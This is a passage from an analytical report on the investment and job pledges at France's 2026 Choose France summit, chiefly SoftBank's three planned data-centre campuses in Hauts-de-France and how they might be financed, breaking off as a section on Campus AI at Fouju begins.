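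Phoenix's project has the widest gap between what the company has defined and what the total includes. The Abu Dhabi-listed group became known for bitcoin mining, which also depends on cheap electricity and specialised chips. Only its 18 MW campus near Lyon, a joint project with DC Max, has a defined size and price. The rest of the €4 billion belongs to a "pipeline" of sites that Phoenix hopes to build across Europe, totalling about 1 GW, roughly half of which would be in France.

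The campus near Lyon is less than 4% of the capacity Phoenix hopes for in France and less than 3% of the money. Starting with a small site is a normal way to enter a market, since it lets a newcomer learn the permit system and find customers. But a pipeline is much less firm than a promise, and most developers expect to drop some of their planned sites. The €100 million is the part of this pledge that an observer can reasonably expect to check in two or three years.

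### The 15,600 jobs

The government does not say whether its 15,600 jobs include temporary construction work, but the individual entries make it unlikely. The lasting jobs that companies forecast add up to about 15,400, excluding the 2,400 indirect jobs at Escaudain and jobs at companies in which an investor only takes a stake. Three entries also forecast construction jobs, as many as 10,100 in total: 8,600 at SoftBank's sites, 1,000 at Escaudain and 500 at Campus AI's second site. Including these would have brought the total above 25,000. The official figure therefore seems to be a fair count of the long-term jobs that companies forecast.

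The six data-centre projects account for 85% of the money and about 2,600 lasting jobs, or 17% of the total. Counting the 350 jobs at SoftBank and Schneider Electric's factories in Dunkirk would raise that share slightly. VGP, Amazon, the logistics company GXO and InPost account for about 9,750 jobs, more than 60% of the total, with less than 3% of the money.

Investment per lasting job varies enormously:

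| Project | Investment | Lasting jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | €8 billion | 120 | €67 million |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 900 | €50 million |
| Verne and Ardian | €5 billion | 330 | €15 million |
| Campus AI, second site | €7.5 billion | 700 | €11 million |
| Phoenix, French pipeline | €4 billion | 500 to 600 | about €7 million |
| InPost | €500 million | 750 | €670,000 |
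| VGP | €1.5 billion | 5,000 | €300,000 |
| Amazon | €400 million | 3,000 | €130,000 |

Nebius's project involves 500 times as much capital per job as Amazon's warehouses. Data centres need few people because the machines do the work and the staff mainly guard, repair and replace them. This applies to all data centres, so it doesn't explain the ninefold gap in capital per job between Nebius and Phoenix. The cost of chips again explains part of that gap, but the companies must also be counting jobs differently. SoftBank forecasts about 290 jobs per gigawatt, Nebius 500, Verne and Ardian 660, and Phoenix at least 1,000, although Phoenix's figure includes indirect jobs.

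The definition of a job matters a great deal at Escaudain, where Data4 promises 2,400 permanent jobs in the region from a 700 MW campus, or about 3,400 per gigawatt. At SoftBank's rate, a campus of that size would employ about 200 people. Most of the difference is explained by the press kit's description of the 2,400 jobs as indirect, which would normally mean jobs at suppliers and other local businesses. Data4's own release omits the word "indirect", so a resident of Escaudain could easily expect 2,400 jobs on the site.

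The warehouse job figures also have weaknesses. VGP builds and rents out buildings, so most of its 5,000 jobs over six years would depend on hiring by tenants. Amazon's 3,000 jobs cover three new sites and a centre at Ensisheim, in Alsace. Maddyness attributes only 1,000 new jobs to the three new sites, on top of 7,000 Amazon had already announced. Most of the 3,000 may therefore have been public already, although the government excluded previously announced investment from the €93 billion.

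A low number of jobs is not in itself a reason to refuse a data centre, which also supplies computing, buys electricity and pays taxes. But Macron presents Choose France as a source of jobs too, and the turn to data centres has raised the amount invested per job. In his speech beside Son, he credited the earlier summits with €87 billion and more than 50,000 jobs, or about €1.7 million per job. The 2026 summit raised slightly more money but promised less than a third as many jobs.

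## SoftBank's plan for three sites in northern France

Almost half of the summit's €93 billion comes from SoftBank's first phase, three campuses in Hauts-de-France. They would add 3.1 GW of data-centre capacity, tripling the country's total. France had about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025, according to Schneider Electric's chief executive, Olivier Blum, quoted in Le Petit Journal's *Choose France*. SoftBank has published much more detail about its plans for Bosquel than about those for Loon-Plage, which would be the largest of the three.

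### Son, Macron and the two-month deadline

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in 1981 and still runs it at 68. The Tokyo company mainly invests in other technology businesses. It controls the British chip designer Arm and owns about 11% of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Son's fortunes have swung widely. The Currency's *Tech's biggest bull was in despair* reports that three years earlier, after bad bets on start-ups and a halving of SoftBank's share price, he told investors he had cried. By June 2026, Macron was the fourth world leader in two years to host him publicly.

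The French plan is SoftBank's largest AI infrastructure project in Europe, but the company has bigger ones elsewhere. *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026) lists a 10 GW complex in Ohio that could cost $500 billion, and Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American data centres with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX. SoftBank also belongs to a consortium that plans 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates. It will have to divide its money and attention between the French campuses and all of these projects.

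The French sites' main advantage is electricity. The Ohio complex would need about $33 billion of gas-fired power, whereas France already has a surplus. Son told the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche that energy was his first reason for choosing France. He called the country's position as a producer and exporter of energy "absolutely decisive" (Hummel, 2026, *SoftBank to build up AI data centres in France with major investment*).

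The deal grew out of a dinner in Tokyo in early April, according to a Financial Times account cited in Il Sole 24 Ore's *SoftBank invests 75 billion in France to build Europe's largest AI hub*. In a machine-generated transcript in CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI data center*, Son recalls telling Macron that he could try for 2 GW if he had the president's support. Berthelot reports that Son floated investing as much as $100 billion (about €86 billion), which is closer to the final plan. At the plan's average cost per gigawatt, 2 GW would cost about €30 billion, so the two accounts are unlikely to describe the same offer.

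Two months was enough partly because two of the three sites became available that spring. An earlier developer pulled out of Bosquel in March, and EDF, the state-owned electricity producer, invited bids for its land at Bouchain on 24 April. SoftBank named Bouchain in its release 36 days later. The land and grid connections were already prepared, so SoftBank could choose from a list of existing sites.

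### What SoftBank committed to

In the first sentence of its main release, SoftBank announces a "commitment to develop and operate" 5 GW, at a cost of "up to €75 billion". The commitment covers the whole capacity, but the €75 billion is a ceiling, so SoftBank could keep its promise and spend less. The wording is weaker further down, where the first phase "includes plans to deliver" 3.1 GW by 2031 and SoftBank "also plans to develop additional sites across France".

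Read literally, the release is no firmer about the first €45 billion than about the remaining €30 billion. It does give more detail about the first phase, which has three named sites and a completion date. The other 1.9 GW has neither, so there is no date for the full 5 GW to be running.

The Jakarta Post's *SoftBank vows to spend $87.5 billion on AI centers in France* (2026) quotes Son's interview with La Tribune Dimanche, in which he promised "75 billion euros in total", without the qualifier "up to". Two days later, beside Macron, he said that SoftBank had already secured sites for 3 GW and was evaluating others. This overstated its progress, since SoftBank was still only a preferred bidder at Bouchain.

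SoftBank's release contains no condition for the second part. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France*, however, describes the €45 billion as firm and the other €30 billion as dependent on the successful execution of the first phase. It links this condition to a remark by Son in La Tribune Dimanche, but the words it quotes from him contain no condition. Blum came closer to stating one when he told AFP that a second phase could go up to 5 GW. That sounds like an option, but he was speaking as a supplier and could not set the terms.

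ActuIA's reading is still sensible as a forecast. A developer that struggled to fill 3.1 GW would be unlikely to start on another 1.9 GW, and SoftBank could quietly drop sites it has never named. But "firm" is too strong for the first phase too. The release mentions no contract requiring SoftBank to spend the €45 billion, and the final lease at Bouchain depends on permits.

The €75 billion also appears to leave out the most expensive equipment. In CEOInterviews' *Softbank's Son and French President Macron Announce 45 Billion-Euro AI Investment* (2026), Son describes it as the investment in the data centres and says that chips and systems would bring the total close to $750 billion. The $750 billion may be a transcription error, since the machine-generated transcript also attributes some of Son's words to Macron. That would be $150 billion per gigawatt, almost four times what Nebius expects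 to spend per gigawatt at Béthune.

It is easier to believe that SoftBank's figure excludes chips, because its cost per gigawatt is much lower than Nebius's. At Nebius's rate, 5 GW would cost about €165 billion, so someone would have to spend roughly another €90 billion on computers for SoftBank's buildings. SoftBank had not named the customers or the equipment suppliers when it announced the plan.

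### The three sites

SoftBank's release gives no capacity for Loon-Plage, so the figure in the table is the 3.1 GW minus the public capacities of Bosquel and Bouchain.

| | Bosquel | Bouchain | Loon-Plage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 GW | 400 MW | about 1.7 GW |
| Land | 33-hectare business park | former EDF power station | port of Dunkirk |
| SoftBank's position | selected, in a joint venture with Sesterce | preferred bidder | named in SoftBank's plan |
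| Lasting jobs | 400 | about 500, shared with Loon-Plage | about 500, shared with Bouchain |
| Planned opening | 2028 | no separate date | 2031 |

The opening dates come from La Tribune Dimanche, as cited by Hummel. The same article puts the combined capacity of Bosquel and Dunkirk at more than 5 GW, which must be a mistake, because the two sites would have about 2.7 GW between them and 5 GW is SoftBank's target for the whole country.

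Nord France Invest's *SoftBank has chosen the Hauts-de-France region* (2026) forecasts 900 jobs at the three sites, and SoftBank promises that 400 of them will be at Bosquel. SoftBank's main release refers more loosely to "thousands of high-skilled jobs". The three sites and the planned factories in Dunkirk would together provide only about 1,250 lasting jobs, so "thousands" is accurate only if it includes construction workers.

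### Bosquel

Le Bosquel is a village in the Somme, beside the A16 motorway. Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)* describes the site as 33 hectares of immediately available land, with up to 1.4 GW of power and a fast-track connection from RTE. About 240 MW of that was due within two years.

SoftBank is the second company to promise a gigawatt at Bosquel. The first, Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, withdrew in March 2026 to concentrate on the United States, according to Baxtel's *Fluidstack*. The local authority, Somme Sud-Ouest, then reopened the competition, and the site, which has a large grid allocation, quickly attracted SoftBank.

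The winner was a joint venture between SoftBank and Sesterce, a French company founded in 2018 that builds and runs clusters of AI chips for businesses and model developers. SoftBank holds the majority, but its release on Bosquel omits the exact shares and how much Sesterce will pay. Sesterce brings experience of running the computers, and SoftBank's other two sites have no named partner to do this. Sesterce's founders call the project a defining moment for "sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe", although a Japanese company will control it.

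The joint venture also plans a €10 million fund, managed with the Hauts-de-France region, to help local businesses, schools and community organisations use AI. If Bosquel costs as much per gigawatt as the rest of the first phase, the fund would equal less than 0.1% of the investment. The plans also include a community centre on the campus where residents and students could meet.

The Bosquel project has since moved closer to getting its permits. On 17 August 2026, RTE and a company called Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel jointly asked France's public-debate commission, the Commission nationale du débat public, to appoint someone to oversee a consultation. On 2 September, the commission appointed Jean-Michel Stiévenard and Jean Raymond Wattiez as guarantors in *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1* (2026). The decision doesn't mention SoftBank or Sesterce, but Silver Bands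 is presumably their project company, since it is developing the campus they won the right to build.

In this type of consultation, developers present a project to the public while they can still change it, and the guarantors check that residents get proper information and a chance to respond. This one covers the computing centre and its connection to the very-high-voltage grid, so RTE is a joint applicant. The commission's decision sets no dates for the meetings.

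The consultation suggests that 2028 would be tight for a full gigawatt, since Data4 is allowing a year for preparation alone at Escaudain. The 240 MW that the site's promoters expected early on would be enough for a first stage, and the 2028 date probably refers to something of that size, with the rest following as RTE adds power and SoftBank finds customers.

### Bouchain

Bouchain is near Valenciennes, not far from Brookfield's planned campus at Escaudain. Data Center Map's *SoftBank Bouchain* describes a former 250 MW coal plant next to a working 585 MW gas plant. An old power station suits a data centre because it has industrial land and nearby transmission lines. The data centre would draw up to 400 MW, more than the coal plant produced.

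EDF selected SoftBank as "Preferred Bidder No. 1" to design, build and run the data centre under a construction lease, which lets a tenant build on someone else's land. The "No. 1" may mean that EDF kept other bidders in reserve, though it names none. EDF would be SoftBank's landlord and perhaps its electricity supplier, since it offers supply contracts to companies that build on its sites.

SoftBank first carries out technical, environmental and administrative studies, and signs a preliminary lease with EDF during that period. The two companies sign the final lease only once SoftBank has the necessary permits. SoftBank could therefore still withdraw if the studies turn out badly, and EDF has not yet permanently handed over the site. Data Center Map lists the project as planned.

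Lescure, the economy minister, cited the partnership with EDF as a sign of SoftBank's "long-term commitment". EDF knows the site and the grid. But the partnership is weak evidence of long-term commitment, because at the preferred-bidder stage neither company has signed even the preliminary lease.

Bouchain is the smallest of SoftBank's three sites, at about 13% of the first phase, so losing it would shrink the plan but not ruin it. The local authority, La Porte du Hainaut, has more at stake because it also covers Escaudain, another of the three sites. The two campuses in this group of former industrial towns would together draw about 1.1 GW, more than two-thirds of France's total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025.

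### Loon-Plage

Loon-Plage, in the port of Dunkirk, would have more than half of the first phase's capacity. If every gigawatt costs the same, the site would cost about €25 billion, over a quarter of the investment companies announced at Choose France. SoftBank's main release describes the data centre itself in only a few words, and gives no plot size, budget, number of jobs or partner for running the site.

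At Bosquel's density of about 30 MW per hectare, 1.7 GW would need a plot of roughly 56 hectares. This is a rough estimate, because the layout depends on the number of storeys, the cooling system and the space for electrical equipment. Schneider Electric considers Dunkirk well placed to serve London, Brussels and Amsterdam.

The port has a second data-centre project that is easy to confuse with SoftBank's. In SoftBank's release, the heads of the port and the Dunkirk Urban Council say the company's investment comes "alongside an ongoing competitive tender process" for a data centre at the port's Western Harbour. They present the tender as separate, so its capacity should not be counted in SoftBank's 3.1 GW.

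Loon-Plage is the greatest risk to the 2031 deadline because of its size. If the campus opens in 2031, as La Tribune Dimanche reported, more than half of the first phase's capacity would arrive at the end of the period, leaving no time to absorb a late transformer or a legal challenge. SoftBank could finish Bosquel and Bouchain on schedule and still have only 1.4 GW of its planned 3.1 GW. Opening the campus in stages would reduce the risk, but SoftBank's release does not mention any stages.

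### The two factories in Dunkirk

SoftBank would run one of the two factories planned at the port, for enclosures that hold and protect equipment. Schneider Electric would run the other, to assemble power modules, which are prefabricated units that condition electricity and distribute it to the servers. Nord France Invest does not say how the expected 350 jobs would be split between the two factories.

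Prefabrication mainly saves time, because workers can assemble and test the electrical equipment in a factory while builders prepare the site. It also makes sense to produce large units close to where customers will install them. The factories would have to start production before 2028 to help with Bosquel's opening that year, but SoftBank's release gives neither a start date nor a separate budget for them.

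Schneider is a partner mainly as a supplier. Blum said the company would help with the design and provide all the equipment, presumably meaning the electrical equipment Schneider makes, since SoftBank has not named its computer suppliers. The plan gives Schneider a very large customer and a reason to expand in France. It also makes the factories' prospects depend on SoftBank's campuses. If the campuses were delayed, Schneider could sell power modules to other developers, of which northern France should have several, but SoftBank would have to find outside buyers for its enclosures or slow production.

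The cluster's planned products are more modest than the talk of robots suggests. Lescure calls Schneider's plant "robotized", and Macron linked the partnership to the production of AI robots. In its release, SoftBank describes robotics and automation as skills it will bring to the cluster, but the only products it lists are enclosures and power modules. The factories would certainly use robots, but robot production appears only as part of a broader ambition to make Dunkirk a robotics hub.

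### The fast-track report of November

On 10 November 2026, the Chinese news service Cailianshe reported in one sentence that SoftBank had won fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data-centre project in France. The item, Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), does not name the site or the procedure. Neither SoftBank nor EDF has published a capacity of 1.3 GW for any of the three sites, and Bouchain is clearly too small for such a project.

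Bosquel seems the best guess. SoftBank describes it as a 1 GW campus, but RTE has allocated the site up to 1.4 GW. If the 1 GW refers only to the computers, cooling and other equipment could bring the campus's total power draw to about 1.3 GW. Loon-Plage is also possible, either because the fast-track status covers only part of the campus or because the 1.7 GW estimate is wrong. That estimate assumes SoftBank and EDF measure capacity the same way, which they may not.

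"Fast-track" could refer to RTE's accelerated grid connection or to the legal status of "project of major national interest". If the site is Bosquel, the legal status is more likely, because Bosquel already had an accelerated connection when the local authority was looking for a developer. The status would ease the planning and species-protection procedures, and in early September Bosquel had not even begun its public consultation.

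## Who would pay for SoftBank's data centres

SoftBank has announced the cost of its French plan but not how it would be funded. Its release of 30 May does not break the total down into its own capital, partners' money and loans. SoftBank would work with SB Energy, an American power plant and data centre developer in the SoftBank group, and with unnamed "other strategic partners". SoftBank lists the future customers only by type: AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and research organisations.

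Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, called the French plan a highlight of the quarter when he presented the group's results on 6 August. He described the sites but mentioned no tenant or source of funds, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. He also listed $18.5 billion of investments that SoftBank had committed to but not yet paid for: $10 billion for OpenAI, $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss group ABB, and $3.1 billion for DigitalBridge, an American investor in digital infrastructure. The total includes nothing for France. Goto said SoftBank deliberately sets no budget and invests when it sees a good opportunity, so there is no budget to check for the €45 billion first phase.

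SoftBank often announces data-centre programmes long before it settles the financing, so unsettled financing doesn't make the French commitment empty. In February 2026, more than a year after the launch of its American Stargate programme, SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, was asked how the cost would be split between equity and debt. He replied that discussions on the debt were still at an early stage, according to SoftBank Group's published record.

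### From a lease to a loan

A developer seldom pays for a large data centre entirely out of its own pocket. The financing usually goes roughly like this:

1. The developer spends its own money on land, studies, permits and a grid connection. It loses most of this if the project fails.
2. A tenant signs a long lease, often before construction starts, and agrees to pay rent once the capacity is ready.
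3. The developer sets up a separate company that owns the building and the lease.
4. Banks or bond investors lend to that company, with the building and the future rent as security. The developer and its partners put in the rest as equity.
5. The builders receive the money in stages, and the tenant or a cloud company installs the chips.
6. The rent repays the loan, and whatever remains goes to the owners.

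In August a journalist asked Goto about SB Neo, a cloud-computing venture that SoftBank is launching in the United States. He called its borrowing a typical example of project finance, in which the loan depends on the customer's credit. The loan would be "non-recourse" for SoftBank, meaning that if the project failed, the lenders could take its assets but could not pursue SoftBank for the rest of the debt. SoftBank probably has something similar in mind for its French campuses, since SB Energy has a role in both ventures, although Goto was not talking about France.

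How much SoftBank has to raise depends mostly on how much lenders will cover. As an illustration, if they lent 80% of the €45 billion first phase, SoftBank and its partners would need to raise €9 billion by 2031, or less than €2 billion a year. If they lent half, SoftBank and its partners would need €22.5 billion. Without project loans, they would need the full €45 billion, about €9 billion a year. For comparison, SoftBank promised $30 billion (about €26 billion) to OpenAI in 2026 alone.

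The rent has to be large too. If the project companies borrowed the whole €45 billion and repaid it in equal instalments over 20 years at an interest rate *r*, the yearly payment would be:

€45 billion × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻²⁰)

At an interest rate of 6%, this comes to about €3.9 billion a year, and at 8% to €4.6 billion. The higher rate is what SoftBank agreed in September to pay on six-year euro bonds. A more creditworthy tenant could therefore save SoftBank several hundred million euros a year by allowing it to borrow at a lower rate. The tenants' payments would also have to cover staff, maintenance and electricity before SoftBank earned anything.

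A lender that doesn't know the tenant cannot judge whether the rent will be paid. Without that rent, the building is poor security, because few other businesses could use a hall in a Somme village with a gigawatt of power and cooling. A cautious bank would ask SoftBank to guarantee the loan, put in more equity or accept a higher rate, and might well wait until somebody signs a lease. SoftBank can at least offer lenders some certainty about power, since Goto said in August that it had secured 1 GW for Bosquel.

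### The tenant in Ohio

SB Energy's project in Pike County, Ohio, is the best available guide to how SoftBank might finance its data centres in France. The partners broke ground in March 2026, before they had a tenant. In early August Goto said that lease talks were in their final stage, and on 17 August OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 GW of computing capacity, to be built by 2032. The lease runs for 20 years according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), but ten according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Kirkland's figure is more reliable because the law firm worked on the deal.

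Even a lease of that length needed outside support. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* reports that OpenAI will pay only as SB Energy completes the capacity, and will draw on its revenue, cash flow and the capital it raises. Lenders would therefore depend on a young company continuing to grow and attract investors for two decades. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*, Makiko Yoshimura of the rating agency S&P Global calls OpenAI's credit profile "very weak" and cites the risks of AI innovation and heavy competition.

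Nvidia, which will supply the site's AI chips, will use its own credit to support the financing of the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, with an option to do the same for the rest. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* describes this support as residual value guarantees capped at $105 billion. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would make up the difference, up to the cap, if the property turned out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, alongside SoftBank and OpenAI.

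Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, OpenAI owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia is guaranteeing a building that will house its chips. This arrangement makes the project easier to finance while demand is growing. But if OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank could lose rent in Ohio and its OpenAI shares could fall at the same time.

OpenAI is an obvious candidate to lease the French campuses, since it has also leased SoftBank's data centre in Milam County, Texas. French lenders would then probably want a guarantor like Nvidia, and SoftBank would depend even more heavily on OpenAI. Campuses leased to a large, profitable cloud company would be easier to finance. Smaller European customers would spread the risk, but SoftBank would need many of them to fill 3.1 GW. SoftBank could also operate as a neocloud, a company that fills data centres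 with AI chips and rents out the computing, as Nebius does. SB Neo would work this way in the United States, and Sesterce, SoftBank's partner at Bosquel, already runs such clusters. But a neocloud still has to find customers, and lenders would look closely at their contracts.

OpenAI's announcement came five months after the Ohio ground-breaking, which suggests that SoftBank can attract a tenant to a site it has already announced. But the Ohio site had strong backing from the American government, and SoftBank had already invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. Neither advantage would help much in persuading an unrelated company to rent space at Dunkirk.

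### What €14.5 billion per gigawatt buys

SoftBank's price per gigawatt is too low to include a full set of AI chips but rather high for buildings alone. The table converts dollars at €0.86, roughly the rate in June 2026. The last column is inferred from the price and the developer's business, because none of the developers has published a full breakdown.

| Project | Cost and capacity | Cost per gigawatt | Chips |
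|---|---|---|---|
| Data4 at Escaudain | €5 billion, 700 MW | €7 billion | excluded |
| Verne and Ardian | up to €5 billion, 500 MW | €10 billion | excluded |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion, 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion | mostly or wholly excluded |
| Nebius at Béthune | over €8 billion, 240 MW | €33 billion | included |
| SoftBank in Ohio | up to $500 billion, 10 GW | €43 billion | included |
| Stargate | $100 billion, 1.5 GW | €57 billion | included |

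The Stargate figures come from the person who questioned Goto in February, and Goto neither confirmed nor corrected them. The Ohio estimate includes about $33 billion for gas-fired power, but would still be about €40 billion per gigawatt without it. Developers also measure capacity differently. Ohio's 10 GW is the total power supply, of which about 8 GW would reach the computers, so its cost per gigawatt of computing is a quarter higher than the table shows. The projects still fall into two groups, with none costing between about €15 billion and €33 billion per gigawatt.

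SoftBank's figure is nearly 50% higher than Verne's and about twice Escaudain's. The extra money could be for batteries, networks, more expensive cooling or a reserve for rising prices. SoftBank may also be measuring its 3.1 GW as power for the computers alone, which would mean more building and electrical equipment per gigawatt. SoftBank seems less likely to have included a few chips, since Son spoke of chips and systems as a separate cost.

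Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio suggests that about €15 billion is a plausible price for a campus in France. If the whole $105 billion applies to the first 4.25 GW, the guarantee is capped at about €21 billion per gigawatt of computing, for land, power and buildings. The comparison is rough because a cap on guarantees is not a construction budget, and the Ohio project needs its own power plants, while those in France already exist.

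The chips for the first phase alone would cost roughly €58 billion at Nebius's cost per gigawatt, or about €88 billion at Ohio's, and someone other than SoftBank would have to pay for them. A large tenant could buy the chips itself or lease them from a finance company. A neocloud would usually borrow against its customers' contracts. Whoever pays would have to replace the chips at least once during a 20-year lease, because chips go out of date much faster than buildings. SoftBank's pledge covers less than half the cost of a working AI data centre, and the rest depends on companies that have not yet made any public commitment.

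### How much SoftBank could put in itself

SoftBank has very large assets but not much spare cash. At the end of June 2026 its holdings, less debt, were worth a record ¥72.3 trillion, or about $457 billion at September's exchange rate of 158 yen to the dollar. Its cash had fallen from ¥3.5 trillion in March to ¥2.3 trillion because it had repaid bonds and made investments. SoftBank's policy is to keep enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments, which Goto put at ¥1.5 trillion. That left about ¥0.8 trillion to spare, or roughly €4 billion, which is less than a tenth of the cost of the first phase in France.

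Most of the money would therefore have to come from borrowing or selling assets. SoftBank judges how much it can safely borrow mainly by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. SoftBank Group's *Investor Relations* lists a limit of 25% in normal conditions and 35% in extraordinary ones. The ratio was 13% at the end of June, which Goto called "very safe" or perhaps too safe.

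These figures are enough for a rough estimate of SoftBank's borrowing room. A ratio of 13% with ¥72.3 trillion of net assets implies holdings of about ¥83.1 trillion and net debt of ¥10.8 trillion. By early August, falling markets had cut the net assets to about ¥58.3 trillion. If the debt had not changed, the holdings were then worth ¥69.1 trillion and the ratio was just under 16%. SoftBank could borrow and invest a further amount *x*, in trillions of yen, until:

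(10.8 + *x*) ÷ (69.1 + *x*) = 0.25

This gives about ¥8.6 trillion (€47 billion), a little more than the cost of the French first phase. But the $18.5 billion already committed elsewhere would use up a third of that, leaving about €31 billion. SoftBank could not pay for the whole first phase with its own debt and stay within its limit unless its holdings rose in value or it sold some of them. If project lenders covered 80%, SoftBank could easily provide the remaining €9 billion, and non-recourse loans would probably not count towards the ratio.

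The amount SoftBank can borrow also changes quickly, because it depends on share prices. On 23 June, SoftBank's stake in Arm was worth ¥55 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). That was about two-thirds of all its holdings. S&P raised the outlook on SoftBank's credit rating from negative to stable in July, mainly because Arm's share price had risen. If SoftBank paid for its existing commitments with debt and its holdings fell about a quarter from their August value, the ratio would reach 25% before it had borrowed anything for France.

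OpenAI shares are harder to borrow against because the company is not listed and its shares have no daily market price. SoftBank's total investment will reach $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company, and it values the shares mainly by what investors paid in the latest funding round. Goto announced in August that banks had nonetheless agreed to $10 billion of financing secured on them. A stock-market listing would give lenders a clearer price and make it easier for SoftBank to sell, but the market price could be lower than SoftBank's valuation.

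SoftBank can still borrow large amounts, though its dollar borrowing is expensive. Its new foreign bonds pay 8.625% to 9.75% in dollars and 7.125% to 8% in euros, according to *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*, a September Reuters report carried by KSL. SoftBank also sold ¥1 trillion of bonds to Japanese retail investors that month. The dollar rates are high for a company whose debts equal only about a seventh of its assets, probably because those assets are volatile. The foreign bonds were for SoftBank's last payment to OpenAI, so they did not fund the French campuses.

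### The November loss

On 10 November, SoftBank reported a loss of ¥1.1 trillion ($7 billion) for the three months to September, against a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier. Kageyama (2026) notes in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that SoftBank's results are hard to predict because it invests in companies whose fortunes tend to be volatile. Much of a quarterly profit or loss is a change in the paper value of the shares SoftBank holds, so it is little guide to whether the company can pay for construction.

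SoftBank's loss on power equipment is more relevant to France. The company wrote off ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) over six months after changing its plans for electricity at its American data centres, including in Ohio. *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes about three-quarters of the loss to advances to manufacturers that SoftBank cannot get back, and the rest to changed contracts and settlements. SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion towards such equipment by the end of September. It could receive up to $2.1 billion in rebates, depending partly on whether it buys more equipment over the next ten years.

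SoftBank had tried to secure scarce equipment before it knew exactly what its projects would need. This can make sense when a missing turbine might delay a whole campus, but the bill shows that a wrong guess can be expensive. SoftBank should avoid this particular risk in France because the country has surplus electricity. Goto told investors that building a power plant as well, as in the United States or Japan, doubles the capital cost. That looks exaggerated next to the $33 billion estimate for Ohio, but a French campus has one fewer large item to finance. Transformers and cooling equipment still carry some of the same risk if SoftBank orders them before a tenant has settled the design.

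### The queue of other projects

France has to compete with SoftBank's other data centres for engineers and management time as well as money. The American projects are further ahead:

| Project | Tenant | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | first building under construction and on schedule in August 2026, according to Goto |
| Pike County, Ohio | OpenAI | ground broken in March 2026, lease announced in August, service due from 2028 |
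| France, first phase | none announced by August 2026 | sites selected, studies and permits under way |

SB Energy would be building in France and Ohio at the same time. In Ohio it also has to build 10 GW of power generation, 9.2 GW of it gas-fired, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the first 800 MW of data-centre capacity there is due in 2028. Bosquel is due to open the same year. SB Energy has raised about $19 billion for its projects since SoftBank founded it in 2019, and the French first phase alone would cost more than two and a half times that.

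The company has relevant experience, with about 5 GW of power generation and storage built or under construction. It also filed confidentially in May for a possible stock-market listing, which could raise equity without drawing on SoftBank's balance sheet. But new shareholders would probably put Ohio first, since it already has a tenant and a guarantor. If money or equipment ran short, SoftBank would find it much easier to slow down in France, where it has not yet promised a tenant any capacity.

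### Doubts and replies

Observers had begun to question SoftBank's financing well before the November loss. Webhosting.today (2026) reports that analysts think the second €30 billion of the French plan depends on both the first phase and SoftBank's finances. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank’s debt-fuelled AI bet faces its reckoning at earnings*, asks how Son will fund tens of billions in AI commitments as existing debt falls due. Both concerns could hold even if SoftBank is healthy, because a healthy company can promise more than it can finance at once.

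Goto replied that SoftBank has net assets of nearly ¥60 trillion and that the financing market is "not bad". The broker XTB similarly argued that the August results did not support many of the claims about nervous lenders. Investors did lend in the September bond sales, which partly supports this view, although the terms suggest that they saw more risk than Goto did.

He also rejected the idea of a bubble, arguing that the supply of computing falls far short of demand. OpenAI's lease in Ohio is good evidence that at least one customer wants capacity on this scale. But at the price in Nebius's recent contracts, more than $20 million a year per megawatt, customers would have to spend about $62 billion a year on 3.1 GW of computing in France. The rent on SoftBank's buildings is a small part of that total, so prices could fall a long way and still cover it. The greater danger is that too few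 customers want computing in northern France. Nobody would then buy the chips, and SoftBank would have little reason to finish the buildings.

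## Campus AI: Emirati money with a French public bank, Mistral and Nvidia

Campus AI, the joint venture of MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia, has a tenant, a grid contract and permits for its first buildings at Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris. That puts it ahead of the other gigawatt-scale projects in France. SoftBank had announced no tenant for its French sites by August 2026. Campus AI's developers present Bpifrance's stake as a guarantee that French interests will be protected.

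### From the Emirati agreement to Fouju

On 6 February 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, Macron and the president of the United Arab Emirates, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced an AI partnership. The four partners presented their joint venture at Choose France on 19 May and said they wanted to build Europe's largest AI campus. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of municipalities that includes Fouju, gives both dates in its *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026).

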